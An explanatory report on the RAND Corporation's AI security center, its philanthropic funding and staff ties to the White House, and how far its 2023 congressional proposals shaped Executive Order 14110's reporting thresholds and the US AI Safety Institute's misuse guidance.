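# RAND's AI center and its influence on US executive branch AI policy

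## RAND's AI center, its funding and its people in government

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, that has advised the US government since shortly after the Second World War. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) studies the security risks of advanced AI, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and how developers can stop foreign states from stealing their models. Until late 2025, RAND did most of its AI policy work in the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which is now part of CAST. People have moved between RAND and the White House, and RAND researchers brief federal officials and write proposals for them. How much this has shaped federal AI policy is disputed. Critics, including Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argue that technology investors have bought influence in government by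 funding nonprofits like RAND. RAND says its funders do not decide its findings.

### RAND and the center

RAND took in $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *How We're Funded*. Federal agencies supplied about $334 million, or 71 percent, and more than half of that came from the Pentagon and other national security agencies. Foundations and other donors gave about $91 million, and private companies paid $2.9 million.

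RAND does part of its federal work through federally funded research and development centers. Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as research institutions that depend on federal money but are run by contractors. They are meant to provide research that neither the government nor the private sector could supply well alone, and each has a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. RAND operates four. Project AIR FORCE dates from 1946 and the Army's Arroyo Center from 1982. The National Defense Research Institute serves the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy and others, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center serves the Department of Homeland Security.

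CAST is not one of the four but part of a separate division, Global and Emerging Risks, and RAND describes much of its research as independently initiated and donor-supported. The center can therefore study subjects that no agency has asked about, often with money from philanthropists.

CAST was formed on October 1, 2025, by the merger of TASP and the Meselson Center. TASP had worked on how AI, biotechnology and other technologies with both civilian and harmful uses change competition and threats between countries. The Meselson Center had worked on biological risks. Their work already overlapped. In a project from around the time of the merger, researchers from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 AI tools for biology, closely studied 57 of the most capable, and rated 13 of those a high priority for safeguards. CAST also runs Canary,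 a joint initiative with the evaluation group METR that tests the risks of frontier models, and studies how governments could control computing power as a tool of AI policy.

RAND says publicly that it does not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes. But when it advertised for a research lead on AI security policy at CAST, the duties included leading the center's engagement with the White House and regulators and turning technical conclusions into policy recommendations. Those duties are compatible with RAND's statement if "advocate" means campaigning for a bill or a party, but harder to reconcile with it if the word means urging an official to adopt a particular rule.

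### The federal offices and the executive order

Several executive branch offices share responsibility for AI policy. The National Security Council coordinates defense, intelligence and foreign policy for the president. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and brings agencies together on technical questions. Under Biden, its director, Arati Prabhakar, was also an assistant to the president, which gave her what E&E News' *Her job* called "a direct line of influence to the Oval Office." The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. Since 2023, NIST has also had a body that tests AI models, first called the US AI Safety Institute and now, after two name changes, CAISSI.

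The organization chart is only a rough guide to who decides. OSTP kept a role in AI and biology under Trump. A July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research told it to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where the two fields meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But in October 2026 the White House AI portfolio went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). A month later the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

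An executive order is a written instruction from the president to these agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. A president can use one to set deadlines, demand reports, or tell an agency to use a power that a law already grants. A president cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not appropriated or to create a power over private companies that no statute contains. The next president can cancel an order with a signature. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his order on AI, on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

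A fairly small group of White House and agency staff writes an executive order, often quickly and out of public view. Who those people are and whom they ask for advice probably matters more than it would for a bill that has to pass both chambers of Congress.

### Moves between RAND and government

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, is the best-documented case. He had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, he coordinated work on technology and security at the National Security Council, was OSTP's deputy director for national security, and held the rank of deputy assistant to the president. RAND (2022) announced his appointment on June 7, 2022, and he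 took over on July 5. He had been out of government for more than a year when Biden signed the AI order, so any part he had in it was as an outsider, although he knew the offices and many of the people in them.

Jeff Alstott came to RAND from the same two White House offices and became the founding director of TASP. He had been assistant director for technology competition and risks at OSTP and a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a biography for an AI conference in Singapore. Before that, he managed research programs at IARPA.

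The April 2025 biography also lists Alstott as an expert at the National Science Foundation, where he ran a program on forecasting technology and improving returns from research spending. He therefore held a federal role while directing a RAND center. The description fits a program the foundation opened in June 2023, *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)* (2023), although this match is an inference. The foundation awards research grants and does not write rules for AI developers, so the post is weak evidence of influence over AI regulation. RAND does not currently list Alstott among CAST's leaders.

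Of the center's current leaders, Steph Guerra has the clearest White House background. She was senior policy advisor for biosecurity at OSTP, according to NCMBC's *Bio*, and had earlier held a science fellowship at the Department of Veterans Affairs. She joined RAND as a senior research resident and now heads CAST's work on AI and biology. Sella Nevo, the center's director, came from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning for flood forecasting and other humanitarian work. RAND's *Staff* lists Bill Zito as head of AI policy and Erich Devendorf as head of AI security but doesn't describe their earlier careers.

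At a more junior level, Byron Cohen advised the White House pandemic office and then DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, before becoming a research resident in AI and biosecurity at RAND. James Gimbi, a visiting expert on AI security, was previously a policy advisor in the Senate, according to RAND's *James Gimbi*.

Moves from RAND into government are much less well documented than moves in the other direction. In a job advertisement for its AI evaluation team, RAND said that alumni had gone on to the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and Congress, as well as to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. RAND did not name them or give dates, so it is unclear whether any of them worked on AI policy in those places, or under which president.

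Most of the moves in which the person is named were from government to RAND. Former officials bring contacts and a sense of what an agency can use, but they could not have carried RAND's ideas into jobs they held before joining RAND. The pattern is not unique to RAND. Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, traced 35 former Biden staff members who had worked on AI and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks.

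Nevo told an interviewer in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that CAST "has been pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy." His main example was a set of recommendations to the government and AI companies on data centers that could withstand attack by the most capable states. He did not name a federal rule that had adopted them.

### Borrowed staff and fellowships

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow a specialist from a university or nonprofit for a post that is hard to fill. The specialist does federal work for a fixed period but remains an employee of the home institution, which typically keeps paying their salary and benefits. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of that cost. This gives agencies skills they could not otherwise hire, and also means that an organization with outside donors can pay an official's salary.

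While in the White House, Matheny used the law to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at CSET, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described the arrangement in April, drawing on a small batch of documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan later became the White House special adviser on AI.

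Buchanan came from Georgetown, and Matheny had not yet joined RAND, so this was not a RAND placement. The monthly reimbursement also weakens the idea that a donor was paying a White House official, since taxpayers ultimately bore the cost. The remaining tie is through CSET, which Matheny had founded. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later became a large donor to RAND.

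RAND appears to lend staff under the same law. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 352709*, a summary of RAND's federal audit for fiscal year 2024, lists $2.00 million under "Intergovernmental Mobility of Federal, State, and Local Employees." The figure covers all of RAND and has a Defense Department program code. It would pay for perhaps a dozen people, and nothing in the entry indicates that they worked in the White House or on AI.

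Fellowships also bring people with technical knowledge into policy work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit that has received Open Philanthropy money, recruits such people and pays them while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. The host gets a staff member at little or no cost, and the fellow may work in the office where staff draft policy. Fellows in RAND's own Technology and Security Policy Fellowship stay at RAND and advise officials from there. In *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, Matheny told Schneider in 2023 that these fellows choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and give the other 20 percent to policy analysis for officials, who might include an assistant secretary of defense or of state.

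### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI-related work at RAND in April 2023. Politico reported in December 2023 that that year's gifts came to more than $15 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the larger gift as $10.5 million, so the April gift must have been around $5 million. The later gifts appear in the records of Open Philanthropy and of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, including Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

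| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | about $5 million | Emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a China research center, a research fund |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training program, research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as in October 2023 |

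The gifts total a little over $31 million in about two years. Open Philanthropy left the spending of the five later gifts to Matheny's discretion, and he divided the money among programs. Open Philanthropy explained this choice for one of the 2024 gifts by writing that its staff had "been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security."

The 2023 gifts equaled a little over 4 percent of RAND's revenue in fiscal year 2022, which was $356.2 million according to InfluenceWatch, citing RAND's own accounts. That share probably understates their importance to AI work. Most of RAND's income pays for studies that a client has ordered, while a gift at the president's discretion can start work that no client has requested yet. A comparison with the budget of TASP or CAST would be more useful, but RAND breaks down its published revenue by funder, not by center. The only gift in the table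 that went to TASP by name came in August 2024, nearly ten months after Biden signed the AI order, though some of the 2023 money may still have reached the center's researchers through the research fund.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic, the AI developer, from its first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Critics argue that an investor in an AI company pays for research centers, people from those centers enter government, and the government adopts policies that the company likes. Cruz made this argument in letters to federal agencies in 2024, writing of reasonable concerns that borrowed AI staff were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people." Another Anthropic investor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led the same funding round and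 is among the philanthropic supporters that RAND lists for CAST's parent division.

The financial ties are real, but no document made public so far shows a donor asking Matheny, Buchanan or RAND for a policy. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Its main example of a shared policy is the limit on selling advanced chips to China, which Buchanan helped design. Anthropic's letter supporting those controls dates from 2025, after Biden had left office, so it is evidence that Anthropic agreed with the policy, not that it directed it. Donors can still shift a debate without giving instructions, by paying more people of one outlook to work on it full time.

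Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that both Trump and Biden had used the personnel law to hire AI experts. RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it. Matheny told Schneider that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results.

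That answer fits an Air Force contract better than Open Philanthropy's gifts. Because the gifts were discretionary money, Matheny could also choose the research questions, which gave the foundation less control over the work and made his own ties matter more. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

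Matheny also had a direct tie to Anthropic. In September 2023 the company named him one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board. Trustees hold no shares in the company, so he did not stand to gain from a rise in its value, but the seat gave him a formal role in governing an AI developer. He held it on October 30, 2023, when Biden signed an order requiring the largest developers to report to the government. He stepped down that December, and Anthropic said he wanted to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

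## RAND's proposals and the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 is the main federal policy that critics trace to RAND. Six weeks before Biden signed it, Jeff Alstott of TASP gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals for controlling advanced AI and the manufacture of DNA. The order covered most of the same subjects and used one of the same numbers, and Cruz has argued that it adopted all six proposals. But it required much less of companies than Alstott had proposed.

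### RAND's testimony in 2023

RAND's proposals became more specific over the year. In March, Matheny (2023) gave the Senate homeland security committee eight suggestions, mostly for security agencies, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. One was to treat the powerful computers behind AI as critical infrastructure and to consider tracking where they go and what people use them for. Another was to consider a regulatory framework for AI. He did not suggest how large a computer or model would have to be for a rule to apply.

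In June, Matheny (2023) proposed specific reporting thresholds to the House science committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Companies would have to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it is a convenient trigger for a rule because developers can estimate it before training starts. Matheny also wanted federal contracts to require cloud companies to check who was training large models on their machines, and AI developers to guard their models against theft.

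In his written testimony of September 19, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) went further, arguing that the government needed oversight of AI hardware, training and release because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it online. Four of his six proposals dealt with AI. The other two dealt with gene synthesis, or making DNA to order, because someone who used AI to design a pathogen would still need the physical genetic material.

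His most far-reaching proposal was an independent assessment of the most powerful models, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He told senators that the government could give a model "a green light or a red light" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, hearing transcript, 2023). He also said that no part of government had clear authority to stop a model that would predictably get millions of people killed, and that someone would have to create that authority. He suggested that an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department or the Commerce Department's export control bureau could take on the role, and left the choice to Congress.

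### What the order required

The order's closest parallels to RAND's proposals are in sections 4.2 to 4.4 (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models, and from anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster. Section 4.4 dealt with biological and other weapons, and covered the screening of DNA orders.

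| Alstott's proposal | Sections 4.2 to 4.4 of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips: report them, secure them, and verify customers who run very large computations | Owners report each cluster's existence, location and computing power, above a higher threshold. Commerce proposes rules on foreign cloud customers only. No security standard for clusters | Reporting adopted, customer checks weakened, security absent |
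| Mandatory security against theft for models above 10^26 operations | Companies report what security they have | Weakened |
| Independent assessment before, during and after training, with power to hold a model back | Companies report the results of red-teaming. Nobody gains power to hold a model back | Weakened |
| A safe harbor in which companies and government can share safety problems | No equivalent | Absent |
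| Know-your-customer rules for sellers of synthetic genes and of the machines that make them | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers. Federally funded researchers must buy from those that follow it | Weakened |
| Mandatory screening of genetic material above a threshold such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening of sequences, with no length given | Weakened |

The order did not adopt any of the six proposals in full. It came closest on reporting computing clusters, where it matches Matheny's June testimony better than Alstott's because Matheny had also asked for reports on training runs. Matheny and the order both used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting, while Alstott used it as a threshold for requiring that models be kept secure.

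Section 4.2 required companies to report on their security, not to meet a standard. A company with poor security would have broken the rule in Alstott's second proposal, but it could comply with section 4.2 by describing that security accurately. Companies also had to submit results from red-teaming based on guidance that NIST was to write. Until that guidance existed, a company had to submit results only if it had already tested for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

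The legal powers available to Biden explain much of this. He based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from companies. It contains no licensing system for AI models. He based the cloud rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with foreign threats, and this is probably why the customer checks covered only foreigners. On gene synthesis, agencies could set conditions for research they funded, but section 4.4 gave them no power over a private lab that bought DNA with its own money.

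So the missing powers are weak evidence that the White House rejected RAND's advice. Alstott had told the Senate that the power to stop a model would have to be created. A president does have wide control over what agencies demand from their suppliers, but Sections 4.2 to 4.4 did not take up Matheny's June suggestion of using federal contracts, either for cloud companies or for AI developers.

### The thresholds

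The order set thresholds that would apply until the commerce secretary defined better ones. The reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also covered any computing cluster whose machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Alstott counted chips, so comparing his cluster threshold with the order's requires an assumption about the chip. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second when it works with 16-bit floating-point numbers, a common format for training. On that basis, 10,000 chips perform

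10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations per second,

which is a tenth of the order's threshold. A cluster exactly at the order's threshold would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

The same arithmetic gives a comparison with Matheny's figure from June.

| Source | H100 chips | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, June 2023 | 1,000 | 10^18 | about 3.2 years |
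| Alstott, September 2023 | 10,000 | 10^19 | about 116 days |
| Executive order, October 2023 | about 100,000 | 10^20 | about 12 days |

These times assume that every chip runs at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs often get less than half of that, so 12 days would be more like a month. The order also did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 chips might have been enough to reach its threshold.

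The threshold for clusters rose about a hundredfold between Matheny's testimony and the order, while the threshold for training stayed the same. A company with 10,000 chips did not have to report its cluster, but it still had to report any model it trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take four months or more on that cluster. Because of the higher cluster threshold, the government did not get early notice of mid-sized clusters, including those whose owners rented them out and trained no models themselves.

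Few if any companies would have had a model above the reporting threshold when Biden signed the order. Alstott had described 10^26 operations as several times more than any existing AI system had needed. But the rule also applied to companies that were planning to train models above the threshold.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. It gave no reason, but the reason is probably that a model trained only on genetic data can be useful for designing biological molecules with far less training than a general chatbot needs, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed it. A hundred H100s could reach 10^23 operations in about 12 days, so a small company or a well-equipped university could train such a model. The lower threshold also fit poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use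 foundation model, which required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. Many biological models are smaller and trained on narrower data, so it is unclear whether their developers would have had to report.

RAND's three testimonies in 2023 do not contain a separate threshold for biological models, the order's network speed, or its figure of 10^20 operations per second. RAND may have suggested these privately, but the public record does not connect them to RAND.

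### The evidence on authorship

On September 13, 2024, Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that RAND "apparently had an outsized role in drafting the AI Executive Order," especially in section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). As evidence, he wrote that Politico had reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. He also wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later tried to play down that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

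The rest of Cruz's evidence was the resemblance between the texts. He wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's proposals. That is roughly true of five, if "captures" means dealing with the same subject, but not of the safe harbor. Cruz also overlooked the difference between describing one's security to the government and having to meet a standard. He cited the testimony and the order as a whole, without matching individual provisions. He was also out of date on at least one point, describing Matheny as a trustee at Anthropic nine months after Matheny had stepped down.

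RAND has partly confirmed its role in the order. In December 2023, its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday responded in general terms, describing RAND's job as doing research and sharing it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (September 2025) quotes a more specific answer from a spokesperson, who said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" when policymakers asked for it.

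This answer is compatible with much of what Cruz reported. Matheny could have known and spoken about his researchers' work without doing any of it. "Technical expertise and analysis" could mean a phone call about chip speeds or several pages of text ready to paste into a draft. It is therefore well established that RAND helped with the order at officials' request, but not which provisions it helped with or whether any of its wording survived.

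Cruz asked RAND for records that might have settled this. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024), he wanted a list of RAND's meetings with federal employees between June 1 and November 1, 2023, and all documents and research that RAND had given the government since Biden took office. He set a deadline of September 27, 2024. No answer from RAND appears to be public. Cruz was in the minority party at the time and could not on his own compel RAND to answer.

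Without those records, the figure of 10^26 operations is the most specific link between RAND's public proposals and the order. Matheny presented it to Congress four months before Biden signed the order. But a less round number would be stronger evidence, because anyone who wanted a round threshold slightly above the largest models of 2023 would probably have chosen the next power of ten. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, also used 10^26 as an example. It proposed reporting duties and possibly licenses for the most capable models.

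Other ideas in the order were already circulating too. In May 2023, the White House announced plans for assessments of AI systems in a fact sheet, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated in *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation that Protects Americans' Rights* (2023). In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased models from theft. These promises came two months before Alstott's testimony and cover much of his second, third and fourth proposals.

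Senator Mitt Romney opened the September hearing by listing similar ideas he had already heard: a new AI agency, expert testing before release, and control over where powerful chips go. His list was not fully independent of RAND's proposals, because he sat on the committee that had heard Matheny suggest tracking AI hardware in March. RAND was one source of these ideas, but it is hard to say how much each source contributed.

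The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, also made proposals that resembled Executive Order 14110. In August 2023, it urged Biden to issue an executive order immediately. Its requests included a White House council on AI, which the order created. Few people would conclude from this alone that the center drafted the order. The case for RAND's influence is stronger because RAND says that policymakers asked for its help.

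### What became of the rules

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require the first reports from AI developers. In September, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule. Companies would have had to report every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office that Alstott had suggested could oversee AI, issued the proposal.

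The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reporting system had lasted about a year. Trump issued a new order on January 23, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes it as instructing senior officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI models.

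The rules on foreign cloud customers had a separate legal basis. They built on an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, to make cloud companies keep better records on foreign customers. Commerce proposed the new rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Biden left office.

Gene synthesis screening lasted longer. Alstott's figure of 50 base pairs reappeared in the screening framework that OSTP published in April 2024. To supply federally funded researchers, sellers would have to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more at first, and sequences of 50 or more from October 2026. Nucleotides are the letters of DNA, and each pair of letters in a double strand is a base pair. A lower limit makes it harder for a buyer to order a dangerous gene in short pieces and join them together, but it also creates more false alarms, because short stretches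 of DNA are more likely to occur in harmless organisms too.

The match with Alstott's number is again weak evidence of influence. The Department of Health and Human Services recommended a move to 50 nucleotides in its October 2023 guidance, a few weeks after Alstott's testimony, but it had been revising that guidance since 2020. The framework outlasted the order that called for it. In May 2025 Trump told OSTP to revise or replace it, but kept Biden's stated aim of "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening.

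## RAND and the US AI Safety Institute

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing the most capable AI models. In November 2023, NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to help with this work. NIST reportedly planned to give RAND one of the institute's first research awards, and six members of Congress objected to how NIST was choosing recipients. RAND appears not to have received an award, but it joined the institute's consortium and commented on its draft guidance. The institute also cited two RAND studies.

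### The institute's task and budget

NIST (2024) described the institute's job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI. The guidelines were voluntary, so the institute's influence depended on whether developers trusted its technical work.

The institute had little money for that work. In early 2024, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million for it, according to VentureBeat. That May, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute. FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* quotes Locascio as saying it would be "very, very tough" to keep writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research without more money. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than twice that $6 million.

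The institute also needed rare skills. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon requires knowledge of both AI and weapons, and much of that knowledge is secret or closely guarded. NIST therefore planned to pay for outside research, and it invited companies, universities and nonprofits to join a consortium and contribute their expertise.

### The planned award and the House letter

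On November 2, 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that they planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. A committee spokesperson gave this account to Politico (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*) and said there was no apparent competition for the funding and no public notice of it. Committee members grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plans at a public listening session on November 17 or a congressional briefing on December 11.

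An AI researcher and a person who worked on AI policy at a large technology company, both unnamed, told Politico that RAND was one of the two groups. Neither the committee's spokesperson nor NIST would confirm it, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. Politico did not report how much money RAND might have received or what the research would have been.

Six leaders of the committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST on December 14. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists them as Frank Lucas, Zoe Lofgren, Mike Collins, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Foushee. They asked NIST for a briefing and told it to award research money transparently and on scientific merit. They also criticized the field as a whole, writing that its findings were "often self-referential"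 and that its researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They warned that developing good tests could take years and "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right."

The letter did not name the groups that NIST planned to fund, but the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks in a footnote as an example of research without academic peer review.

The lawmakers objected to how NIST chose its partners and to the quality of those partners' research, but they were not trying to stop the institute's work. Two months later, Stevens and Obernolte led a request for another $10 million for the institute, which Lofgren also signed, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Haley Stevens's office.

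NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made." This is hard to reconcile with the committee's account of the November 2 briefing, unless NIST changed its plans after the briefing. NIST later gave $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint center on testing AI, but no public evidence connects that award to the 2023 plans.

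The episode is therefore moderate evidence that NIST wanted to work with RAND from the start, but it is not evidence that RAND was paid or that anyone there asked for the money. Matheny had urged Congress in June 2023 to make sure NIST had the resources it needed, but many supporters of AI testing wanted the same thing.

### RAND's biological research

RAND's work on biological weapons is a good test of the lawmakers' criticism. Alstott told the Senate in September 2023 that existing AI models could help non-state actors mount biological attacks, but RAND had not yet published a controlled experiment on the question.

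In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published the results of such an experiment in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams of three played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. They had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts then scored how viable each plan was.

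The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the plans written with a language model and those written without one. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated information already online.

Alstott's claim could still be true in a narrow sense, because a model can help with a task even if a search engine would have helped just as much. But senators deciding whether to regulate AI needed to know how much danger the models added, and RAND's own experiment did not support the testimony's alarm about that.

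The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. With only a handful of teams for each set of tools, it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models. The teams wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so the results have little bearing on whether a model could help someone carry out a plan. The models dated from 2023, so the findings cannot be applied to today's much more capable ones.

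RAND researchers reached a more worrying conclusion in 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety tests had underestimated the danger by assuming that developing biological weapons depends on hands-on skill that a model cannot put into words. They tested three models released in 2024 and concluded that all three could give accurate guidance on technically difficult steps relevant to these weapons. Unlike the 2024 experiment, their study did not compare people who had a model with people who had only the internet, so the change in RAND's conclusions could reflect better models, a different method, or both.

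The lawmakers' criticism of the 2023 testimony was fair, because the testimony went further than the published evidence. Their footnote probably referred to an October 2023 interim report on the same experiment, released two months before they wrote. RAND deserves credit for publishing the final results, which weakened its own case for regulation.

### RAND's part in the institute's guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its first draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. The guidance advises developers on how to keep people from using their models to cause deliberate harm. It cites RAND twice in 50 endnotes, alongside work by universities, AI companies and other think tanks.

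One of the two citations, to the January 2024 experiment, supports advice that developers should estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with the tools the attacker already has. RAND's researchers made this comparison between teams with and without a language model. The institute also cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for the same advice, so the idea did not come from RAND alone. The advice does not always favor stricter rules. A developer could use it to argue that a model is safe to release because it adds little to what a search engine can do.

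The other citation is to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report led by Sella Nevo, now the director of CAST. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The report describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last, from amateurs to the best-resourced states.

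The institute cited the report when advising developers to consider the resources, motives and sophistication of each possible thief, but it did not use the five levels in its advice on model theft. It told developers to match their security to the risk and let them decide how much was enough. It also advised them to adjust or halt development until they had dealt with the risk of theft. This advice was stronger than the order's requirement to report on security, but it was voluntary, unlike the rule Alstott had proposed.

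The draft also advised companies to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. This resembled Alstott's safe harbor mostly in name, since his was for companies and the government. The institute cited work from outside RAND for its version.

RAND sent the institute public comments on the draft in September 2024. In RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), researchers from TASP and a RAND health program asked for more specific advice on three subjects:

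- bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws
- threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how
- risk thresholds, which mark how much risk is too much

Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for this advice to a federal agency, although RAND made it public and anyone else could comment too.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. It gave more detailed advice on threat profiles, advising developers to list each task an attacker would have to complete and how the model might help with it. New appendices applied the guidance to chemical, biological and cyber risks. The advice on thresholds became less specific. The first draft had advised developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile. The second draft's planning section instead advised them to choose safeguards to match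 a model's expected abilities and to consider how much risk they were willing to tolerate.

So the second draft gave more detail on one of RAND's requests and less on another. Even the match on threat profiles is weak evidence of influence, because other commenters may have asked for the same thing. The second draft did cite RAND more often. It cited the experiment again, in a note alongside OpenAI's research on biological threats, and the report on model weights for advice on preventing the theft of large amounts of data.

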